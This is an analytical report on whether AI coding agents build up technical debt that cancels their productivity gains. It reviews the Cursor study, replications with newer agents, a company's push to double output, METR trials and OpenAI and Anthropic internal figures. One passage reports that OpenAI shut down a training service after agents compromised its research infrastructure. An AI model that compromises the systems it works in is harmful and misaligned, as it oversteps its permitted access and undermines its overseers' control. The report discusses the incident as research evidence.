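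The paper also contains an arithmetical error that overstates the effect of debt. It reports that doubling complexity cuts lines added by 64.5%, and that doubling warnings cuts them by 50.3%. Because both sides of the equation are in logarithms, doubling complexity actually multiplies lines added by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, which is a cut of 39%. Doubling warnings cuts them by 33%. The published percentages are the increases that would come from halving each measure. Halving complexity, for example, would multiply lines added by 2^0.718, or 1.645. The researchers seem to have dropped a minus sign. Their figures for how much debt would cancel the gain are consistent with the correct calculation, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

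### What the estimate leaves open

The 22% is the effect on the next month's output. The longer-run effect depends on ρ, which measures how much one month's output carries over to the next. The paper's results table omits ρ, but it can be recovered by rerunning the model with the data and code in He, Miller and colleagues' *Replication Package for "Speed at the Cost of Quality"*. If ρ were 0.5, a constant monthly effect of −0.25 would eventually reach −0.25/(1 − 0.5) = −0.5, or 39% fewer lines. A constant boost from Cursor would also double, so debt would still remove a quarter of it.

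The value of ρ matters more if people stop using Cursor. The boost then ends but the complicated code remains, so the model predicts output will fall below normal. He et al. did not find this, so either something offset the drag or the drag was smaller than calculated.

Growth in codebase size probably offsets some of this drag. The −0.718 coefficient compares projects of equal size, and in the same model larger codebases gain more new lines (a coefficient of 0.869). If a codebase and its complexity both grow by 41.6%, the two effects roughly cancel, leaving a gain of about 5% (0.348 × (0.869 − 0.718) ≈ 0.05). The drag therefore applies to complexity beyond what growth alone would bring. The second model estimates Cursor's contribution to that excess at 9%, which would reduce the next month's new lines by only about 6%. But the 9% is a single month's addition and could accumulate, so 6% is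 probably too low. A range of 6% to 22% for the next month's drag is more defensible than either figure alone.

The share of the gain that debt removed also depends on the size of the gain. Within the second model the share is a quarter, but that model's Cursor effect is much larger than the first model's average of 28.6%, or 0.251 in logarithms. The first model's average is presumably what was left after any drag from debt. Adding the drag back gives a gain of about 0.50, of which debt would have removed half. This is only a rough check because it mixes two models, but even half would leave much of the decline unexplained.

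### Whether people gave up on the tool

He and colleagues think abandonment is another highly plausible cause. In their account, developers start out enthusiastic and use the agent for what it does well, such as quick prototypes. They then run into difficult debugging and unusual cases, get frustrated, and use it less or stop. Cursor's direct contribution would then disappear whether or not the code had become harder to work with.

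The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers had no records of who used Cursor or when. They looked separately at months in which somebody changed the Cursor configuration, reasoning that those projects were clearly still using it. Output remained above normal in those months. But anyone who edits a configuration file is working on the project that month, so this method selects for busy months as well as for continued use.

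A month without such a change is also poor evidence that people had stopped using AI, because a team can use an agent every day without editing its configuration file. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined AI configuration files in company repositories and found that developers never modified 73.8% of them after the first commit.

He and colleagues also looked at projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80% of all commits. Complexity and warnings rose more in these projects, as we would expect if Cursor caused the increases, but the gain in output still faded. A lack of interest among other contributors can't explain the fading, because the people who had tried Cursor made most of the commits. They may have stopped using it themselves.

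Debt could also lead to abandonment. An agent may struggle with a function it helped overcomplicate, and its user may then stop using the agent. In that case, debt would have ended the speedup without making ordinary work much slower, and the −0.718 coefficient would leave out part of debt's effect. The burst may instead have ended because the work was done. A researcher who builds an evaluation tool in two months may need to make only small changes in the third.

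A research group can use its agents' usage records to tell some of these explanations apart. If sessions and output both fall, people have either stopped using the agent or run out of work for it, and asking them will show which. If people use the agent as much as before but finish fewer changes, debt is a more plausible cause.

### Replications with newer agents

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis for coding agents that submit whole pull requests, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. The data ran to November 2025. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent rather than from configuration files. They also separated projects with no visible earlier use of AI from those that already had an AI code editor such as Cursor.

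| Measure | Agent was the first AI tool (401 projects) | Project already had an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Static analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

In projects where the agent was the first AI tool, the gains lasted. Lines added tripled in the first month and stayed roughly 50% to 110% above normal over the next six months. Complexity also kept rising, to about 49% above normal by the fifth month. By He and colleagues' coefficient, that much extra complexity would cut output by about 25%, yet output in these projects stayed well above normal. This is good evidence that a rise in complexity of this size doesn't by itself end a speedup within six months.

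However, the study was more likely to find lasting gains because Agarwal and colleagues kept only projects with at least 10 pull requests from agents. This excluded many teams that tried an agent once or twice and gave up, which helps explain the difference from the Cursor study and is consistent with the abandonment explanation.

Activity in the projects that already had an AI editor looks more like a delayed slowdown. They had a small burst at first, but by the sixth month they were adding about 61% fewer lines and making about 35% fewer commits than expected. This is the only result in either study that points to output well below normal.

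This result is also one of the least reliable. The study compared the 117 projects with only 73 controls. The 117 projects' complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the two groups may have been diverging anyway. Only projects that adopted an agent by May 2025 had a sixth month of data, and many adopted later. These projects were also larger and more popular, so people may have had trouble reviewing the agents' changes quickly enough. Earlier debt from the AI editor could also have contributed, but the study can't separate it from the other causes.

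Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalysed the same data to compare projects that had committed instructions for AI tools to their repositories with projects that had not. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 52.7% without instructions and by 26.7% with them. The margins of error overlap, and better-organised teams may be more likely to write instructions, so the instructions themselves may have made no difference.

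More important for the Cursor study, 236 of the 509 traceable projects had no AI configuration, even though each had accepted or received at least 10 agent pull requests. A search for configuration files would have missed nearly half of these adopters. If projects without the files do accumulate more complexity, He and colleagues' sample understates the average rise.

All of this evidence comes from open-source projects, whose contributors can drop a tool or the project itself at any time. A company can require continued use, tests and reviews, so both the gain and the debt might develop differently there. The evidence also comes from older tools. The projects that He and colleagues studied adopted Cursor by March 2025, and Agarwal and colleagues' data end in November 2025. Newer agents may write simpler code or cope better with complicated code, but they also let people produce much more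 code.

### Lines added and research output

Lines added are easy to count but a poor measure of progress. In the first month with Cursor, lines added rose far more than commits, so the average commit grew to about two and a half times its previous size. Some of that increase was probably extra functionality and some wordier code. If a developer later replaces 300 lines with 40, the project has less debt, but the month counts as slow in the model.

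The measure also affects the estimate of how much debt slows work. People who work on complicated code may add fewer lines because each change takes longer, or because the remaining tasks are small, delicate fixes. For example, the inverted variance in the bayesm sampler needed a tiny correction that took a lot of testing to find. Either explanation could account for the −0.718 coefficient, so it isn't an estimate of hours lost.

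Lines added are an even less reliable measure of progress in research code. A group might write its training and evaluation code in March and April, then spend May running experiments and reading results. Its lines added would drop sharply in May, just as its research became most productive. The Cursor study found that the gain faded more slowly in Python projects than in JavaScript and TypeScript ones, but He and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences between the projects rather than the languages.

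A better measure is the time from deciding to run an experiment to having a result that someone has checked. A research group can record it for a recurring task, such as adding a dataset to an existing evaluation. Suppose this task took five days before the group used agents, two days in the first month with them, and four days six months later. The group should find out why the work has slowed since the first month, but it is still a day faster than it was without agents.

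## Separating debt from review queues and other bottlenecks

Recording how long each step takes can help explain why adding a dataset slowed from two days to four. Suppose that in the first month, the researcher spent half a day getting the code right, waited half a day for a colleague to review it, and ran the evaluation for a day. If the code still takes half a day in month six but the review takes two and a half days, the reviewer is overloaded, and refactoring the data loader won't help. If the review still takes half a day but the code takes two and a half days, technical debt may well be the cause.

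Besides technical debt and the tool abandonment that He and colleagues suspected in the Cursor study, at least four other causes can make a speedup fade or keep it from producing finished results sooner.

| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for review | Finished changes stay unmerged for longer, but writing each one takes no more time than before |
| Slow integration | Merged changes pile up, but releases or completed experiments don't increase |
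| Poor choice of work | Changes merge and run on time, but nobody uses the results |
| Correcting output before merging | The gap between an agent's first draft and an acceptable change is long from the start, even in new code |
| Technical debt | Comparable changes take longer as the agent-written code ages, even after subtracting all the waiting |

Debt can itself lengthen a review queue, because a tangled function takes longer to review as well as to change. Recording when the author submitted a change and when the reviewer opened it helps, because only the time between the two is pure waiting. Long correction times are also ambiguous, since an agent may struggle because the task is hard or because the surrounding code is bad. Giving the agent a similar task in a fresh project would help to separate these causes.

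### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of AI's gains remmaintained at successive stages of software production. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. Because so many people had started using AI privately, apparent non-users made a poor comparison group, and the researchers instead matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Their estimates combine the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

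| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Accounts of the paper quote different figures because some give these combined effects and others give the effect of a single generation. Agents that work alongside the developer, counted separately, raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. The usual headline, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. The 30% therefore comes from the other two generations, which raised commits by 140%, so the gap is still large.

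The researchers explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If one stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5 at every stage and an agent doubles the amount of code, output grows by 21% at the next stage and by 9% at the one after that. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%, because people still have to review the code and fit it together.

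This calculation doesn't involve debt, and the gain shrinks even if every line is excellent. A group that writes three times as much code but finishes only slightly more experiments therefore shouldn't assume that its codebase is decaying. However, the researchers derived the 0.25 from the shrinking gains themselves, so it isn't separate evidence that human effort is the bottleneck. The same pattern could arise because AI code uses more lines to do the same job, or because each release now contains more features.

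Some of the extra software also seems to have found few users. From mid-2025, new apps became more common in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, with little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four platforms, and a growing share never reached a modest audience. Either many of the apps weren't worth building or people hadn't discovered them yet, and the researchers can't tell which. A research equivalent would be a group that runs 40 variations of an experiment because each is quick to code, then uses three of them.

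Evidence from companies points more directly to review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of code, meetings and completed work to study 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of finished tasks and projects didn't rise significantly. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Review took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A queue alone wouldn't increase the share of changes needing revision, so these firms were probably also spending more time correcting code before merging it.

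A group's review habits can also change for reasons unrelated to its own agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared how 669 developers worked before and after agents arrived in their repositories. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same changes appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes them to wider trends rather than to the agents. Some of those 228 developers may have used AI without leaving a trace, which would weaken the comparison.

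### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Some of the researchers had also worked on the Cursor study, but this time they had logs of who used AI, when and how much.

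The company reached the target in the tenth month. In the December 2026 version of the paper, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't just cut the same work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

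AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers used difference-in-differences, as in the Cursor study, but compared developers instead of projects. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users, perhaps because of AI tools that the logs didn't capture or for unrelated reasons. Using two stricter methods, they estimated that adoption raised output by only 14% to 18% on average, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level.

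The gain grew with use. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and most of the rest of the gain was associated with the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some of this association must be reverse causation, since people who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written lines. Time alone made less difference, with average gains of 1.32-fold after three months, 1.27-fold after six and 1.41-fold after nine.

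The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's records separate writing time from review time, as the dataset example requires. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 3% less time from the first commit to the opening of the pull request than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, but about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The extra measured time was therefore in review, although these figures exclude any time spent understanding the code before the first commit.

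The queue also got longer across the company. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times fell mainly because more changes skipped detailed human review, so a manager who saw only the overall figure could have concluded that the bottleneck had gone.

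### Merges, reverts and slow-building debt

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and they found that AI-written changes were as likely to merge as others after adjusting for author, month and size. But the drop from 91% to 85% means the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Because the number of pull requests also doubled, the average developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to between six and seven. Some of the most recent ones may have merged after the data ended. The company paid for the rest and didn't use them, and a count of merged changes leaves out that cost.

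The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly across the company, and developers' own revert rates didn't rise when they adopted AI. This is fairly good evidence that the company wasn't merging a lot of obviously broken code, but it is much weaker evidence about technical debt.

People revert a change when they notice it has broken something, usually soon after it merges. They have no reason to revert code that works but is hard to modify. Nobody would have reverted the 2,000-word document limit before someone noticed it, and reverting the original commit at that point would also have removed the data loader. The researcher would have fixed the line instead, so the project's history would show a bug fix rather than a revert.

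The number of reverts can grow even when the revert rate is steady or falling, as with static analysis alerts. In the researchers' model, reverts per developer at the company rose about 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Thinner review could also lower the rate, because fewer people were reading the code closely enough to spot a problem.

Bug fixes are a more worrying sign. They rose 2.6-fold per developer, and their share of all pull requests grew from about 14% to about 20%. This could mean that AI-written code was creating more bugs, or that developers had more time to fix old ones. Part of the rise may also be an artefact, because the researchers classified changes mainly by title and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

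The researchers tested the first explanation by checking what authors did in the 7 and 14 days after merging a change. After AI-written changes, authors opened more bug fixes in the same repository, but new features increased by about the same amount, so the authors were busier in general. This is evidence against a wave of quick failures, but two weeks is too short to catch flaws that appear when somebody extends the code months later. A better test would trace each fix to the lines it repaired and record those lines' age and author, but the researchers lacked the file-level data to do this.

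### What the company study does to the prediction

The stronger form of the delayed-slowdown prediction is that debt wipes out the early gain within months. The company study counts against this, at least for a company with generous tool budgets and many new repositories. Nine months after adoption, the average developer was still ahead of the level expected without AI, and the company's total output peaked in the final month.

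At the company, where logs show that use was rising, the gain lasted. This also makes debt seem a less likely reason that the gain in the Cursor study faded. The settings and tools differ too much for a clean comparison, but the contrast fits the explanation that many open-source developers had stopped using Cursor.

In the weaker form, debt makes each later change take somewhat more work without cancelling the gain. The study can't rule this out, and rising AI use could have hidden it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so token spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. Most of this increase probably reflects people handing more of their work to the tool, which had only just arrived in July. But if the code was also getting harder to change, agents could have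 done the extra work, and the debt would have raised token spending instead of reducing the number of pull requests.

Bad code slows everyone who works on it, including people who never use AI. The main estimate of 1.46 also misses any slowdown that affects AI users and their colleagues equally, because the researchers compare the two groups within the same month. Such a slowdown would still lower the company's total output. That total rose steeply in early 2026, so any shared slowdown was smaller than whatever was pushing output up.

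The age of the code may matter most in the long run. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The increase in older repositories was only 12% and wasn't statistically significant. The company's oldest code is a Ruby program from 2012, so the difference could come from the programming language, from debt that people built up over a decade, or from both. If accumulated debt is the reason, the gain in today's new repositories could shrink over several years as they age, and 28 months of data would be too little to show it.

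These results apply best to research groups that share a library and review one another's changes. Many groups have no regular review, so a review queue can't slow them down. They are more likely to wait for computing time or for someone to interpret the results. Without review, errors also go straight into the code, so these groups may have more debt than the company did, even though they spend less time waiting for review.

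### METR's early-2025 trial and its update

An immediate slowdown must have a cause other than the later effects of debt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such a slowdown in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. According to Dubach's summary, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

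The tools in that trial are far behind today's, so the 19% figure should not be used in a current estimate. It is still a useful example of AI slowing developers down during the task itself, before anyone had to maintain the code. The developers also misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a good reason for a research group to keep records instead of asking people whether the work feels slower.

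METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but warned in February that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

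The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some participants. Tasks were also harder to time because people worked on something else while an agent was running.

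METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new figures understate the gain. That judgement is reasonable, but the confidence intervals for both groups in the second trial include zero. Neither trial measured what happened to the code afterwards.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainer

An agent's code can need a lot of correction before merging even when it passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three established Python projects, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI.

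Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

Some patches were rejected for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the original problem, despite passing. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and newer models might do better. The typical human fix was only about 17 lines long, so the study provides little evidence about large changes.

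The effect on technical debt depends largely on what happens to the rejected half. If a maintainer sends a patch back, its author has to correct it immediately, which slows the work but keeps the flaw out of the code. If nobody reviews the patch carefully, it merges sooner and the flaw becomes debt. The company's move away from detailed human review could therefore have raised both its measured output and its debt. Adding a research script to a shared library because its tests pass carries the same risk.

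### Costs that a timing trial misses

A trial that times individual tasks, as METR's did, measures the work a developer does before declaring the task complete, including writing prompts, waiting for the agent, reading its output, and fixing the mistakes the developer notices. If AI saves an hour of typing but adds two hours of correction, the trial will show a loss of an hour.

Task timings exclude the time a colleague spends changing the code six months later, or a group spends repeating a dozen experiments because of a silent error. They may also exclude the time other people spend on review. They miss some later benefits too. Participants in METR's second trial said that the quality of their work, including how much documentation and how many tests they wrote, differed with and without AI, and better tests could save time long after the trial.

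Running the trial longer wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI and eight with it, a saving of 20%. Over the next year, debt from AI-written code makes every task in the project 25% slower. The same task now takes 12.5 hours without AI and ten with it, so the trial still shows a saving of 20%, even though the task with AI now takes as long as it did without AI at the start. The trial can't detect this loss because tasks with and without AI share a codebase, so the debt slows both equally. To measure it, researchers would have to assign AI to some projects and not others, then time comparable changes in both a year later.

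## What AI laboratories report about their own research code

AI laboratories are well placed to study debt in research code because they can log their agents' work and keep the history of large research codebases. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their own teams. Most of these measure activity, such as lines of code or experiments, but a few help show whether agents' code causes extra work later.

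### Which tasks OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, measures how coding agents are changing the company's own AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
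|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

Researchers also changed what they delegated, which could account for some of the improvement since March. For example, if agents always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of these tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 47%, without the agents improving at either. Such a shift is plausible because *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report, found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring between January and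 August.

For technical debt, the gap between the two types of task matters more than the overall rate. The agents did best at tasks such as watching a training run, which produce little code that anyone will have to maintain. Inference code may stay in use for months, and other people build on it. A failed attempt adds no debt if the researcher throws it away, but it may add some if the researcher patches it until it runs and then merges it.

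### Whether later rework would lower the success rate

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Leaving out the uncertain tasks can change the success rate substantially. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published rate would be 40/60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

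The oracle problem probably makes many outcomes in research code uncertain, and some silent errors would be counted as successes. The script with the 2,000-word document limit ran and gave sensible scores, so a classifier would probably have approved it at the time. Later rework would lower the success rate only if OpenAI judged the task again after the fault was found, and the September report describes no such follow-up.

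The September rates also included tasks in which people helped. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. That help is part of the work of using the agent rather than interest on technical debt, and it may prevent some debt, since at least one person has looked at what the agent was doing. The November rates are stricter because they count only unaided successes, but excluding tasks with human help doesn't reveal faults that appear three months later.

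### Fewer requests for technical help

OpenAI's September report also has evidence that agents make difficult code easier to work with. Researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the questions. Attendance also fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time on other improvements to its systems.

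Researchers also used agents much more for technical help over the same period, so some questions moved from colleagues to agents. Requests to colleagues might therefore not have increased even if debt was making the infrastructure steadily harder to use. The number of faults could have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

Agents can save researchers a lot of time even if the code has as many faults as before. Suppose a confusing default setting wastes an hour for each of 20 researchers, and fixing it would take five hours. The fix is worthwhile because it would save 20 hours. If an agent can get each researcher past the problem in five minutes, the total time lost falls to 100 minutes, which is better for the group. But the fix would now take longer than the time it saves, so the flaw stays in the code.

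This doesn't help with silent errors, because nobody knows to ask about them. A support team that keeps getting the same question may also realise that a shared library is at fault, whereas agents in separate sessions may each write their own workaround. OpenAI's figures can't show how often agents do this.

### Much more code, but few extra experiments

OpenAI's use of agents grew quickly between the two reports. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per day of human work in August, and for 5.7 per researcher in October.

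In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that the November charts show lines of code per contributor up about eightfold, while experiments per researcher have almost levelled off. In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

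We would expect an eightfold rise in code to bring few extra experiments if agents' code were getting harder to use. We would expect the same if the group had run out of computing power, if each experiment had become larger, or if agents wrote more lines to do the same job. The company study in the previous section found a similar gap between stages of work but did not show that debt caused it. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by recording how often experiments that are ready to run wait for graphics cards, and how often the cards sit idle while people fix code. Waiting experiments would mean that computing power is the limit, while idle cards would make debt a more plausible cause.

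On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. Because this drop came soon after agents' total running time had overtaken human working time, it could be mistaken on a chart for a delayed slowdown caused by technical debt. The agents did cause extra work, but through a security failure rather than code that was hard to change.

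In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% of the team could do at least as much with agents as the whole team could without them, a speedup of about 1.7. Respondents presumably allowed for the bad code they had noticed. But METR's first trial found that developers can misjudge even whether AI makes them faster, and three months is too short for much of the technical debt to cause problems.

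### Anthropic's eightfold increase

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modeled what such an increase could mean for research. If the new code is no wordier than the old and each line is as good, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output in every model he tried. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

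Much depends on the assumption about quality and wordiness. If AI code needs twice as many lines for the same job, eight times the lines provides only four times the functionality. If a quarter of that functionality only repairs or replaces earlier AI code, the increase in useful code is threefold. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how wordy the code is or how much of it repairs or replaces earlier AI code.

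The result also depends on the choice of model. Under Demirer and colleagues' formula, with the same values as before, eight times as much code raises output at the next stage by only 26%. The gain would be larger if people could move the hours they save on coding to the other stages. In a July note, METR (2026) also considers it difficult to translate code production into research productivity.

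Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar point in a 2025 post, before agents wrote most of the code. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value. One reader objected that this would require a steep fall in the quality of the code Anthropic commits, even though developers at good organisations remain responsible for what they submit. But well-written code can still have little value if nobody uses the result.

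### Opinions on the quality of Claude's code

In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic describes code by its model Claude as somewhat worse than its staff's own code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. It expects Claude's code to be strictly better within the year.

This is relevant to maintenance because Anthropic considered whether another engineer could understand and build on the code. However, the judgement reflects what many of its staff believe, and they don't all agree. A blind comparison would be stronger evidence, particularly if engineers had to extend the code before rating it.

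Even if the staff are right, eight times as many lines of the same quality would contain eight times as many flaws. The somewhat worse code from late 2025 may also still be in use, with newer code built on top of it.

Anthropic's tests of its models measure other properties of code. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These results are impressive evidence of coding ability, but a much faster program can also be harder to change.

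Anthropic also examined past bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai website. *The Research Loop* reports that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. That is useful because people had let those bugs through, but the figure doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. An incident on a website is also easier to trace than a silent error in an experiment.

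Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's staff use agents to reduce technical debt. In research that included a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 8.6% of tasks in its coding tool, Claude Code, fixed minor annoyances that people would normally put off, such as refactoring code to make it easier to maintain. New features made up 37% of tasks, up from 14%. The 8.6% includes work other than refactoring, and the analysis doesn't show whether people or AI wrote the code that needed fixing. It does suggest that agents make some repairs easy enough to be worth doing.

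The wording of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* makes this kind of work hard to see. The survey asked how Claude affected people's output volume and gave lines of code as an example, while warning that this isn't always a perfect proxy. It equated less output with being less productive. Someone who had spent a week using Claude to merge five data loaders into one would have found that question awkward to answer.

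Other surveys of Anthropic's staff have similar problems. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### METR's estimate of the overall speedup

Model progress is a better test than lines of code because it comes after debugging, review and repeated experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted to measure this progress. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

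Progress at Anthropic should not have nearly doubled if debt had already cancelled the benefit of agents, unless something else made up the difference. This is the best evidence from a laboratory that agents have so far sped up progress despite the debt. It is still far from conclusive, because METR had no control group, research with less clear goals may not have accelerated as much, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

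Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's November figures should count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, OpenAI's should have visibly increased too, yet its experiments per researcher barely grew. The comparison is reasonable, but the number of experiments is a weak measure of progress, because a team that replaces ten poorly chosen experiments with five good ones has probably sped up.

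The acceleration is also too recent for slow-building debt to show. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but if it is roughly right, most of the work that agents led was only a few months old when METR made its assessment.

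### Individual accounts

First-hand accounts show how much the work behind an activity count can vary. *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, uses the company's coding agent, Codex, to turn ideas about training data into interactive charts. The account is an anecdote on a company website that promotes the tool, but it is a believable example of an agent saving time on one-off code. The code carries little risk of debt unless a colleague starts making decisions with one of the charts.

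In January, by contrast, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude (Fortune, 2026). These pull requests were for product code rather than research code, and the counts don't show how many of the 49 changes somebody later had to correct.

An OpenAI team built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Its agents produced about a million lines in 1,500 pull requests over five months, according to a summary by daily.dev, or roughly 670 lines per pull request. OpenAI's account of the project includes a section on "entropy and garbage collection", so the team evidently had to think about decay and clean-up within those five months.

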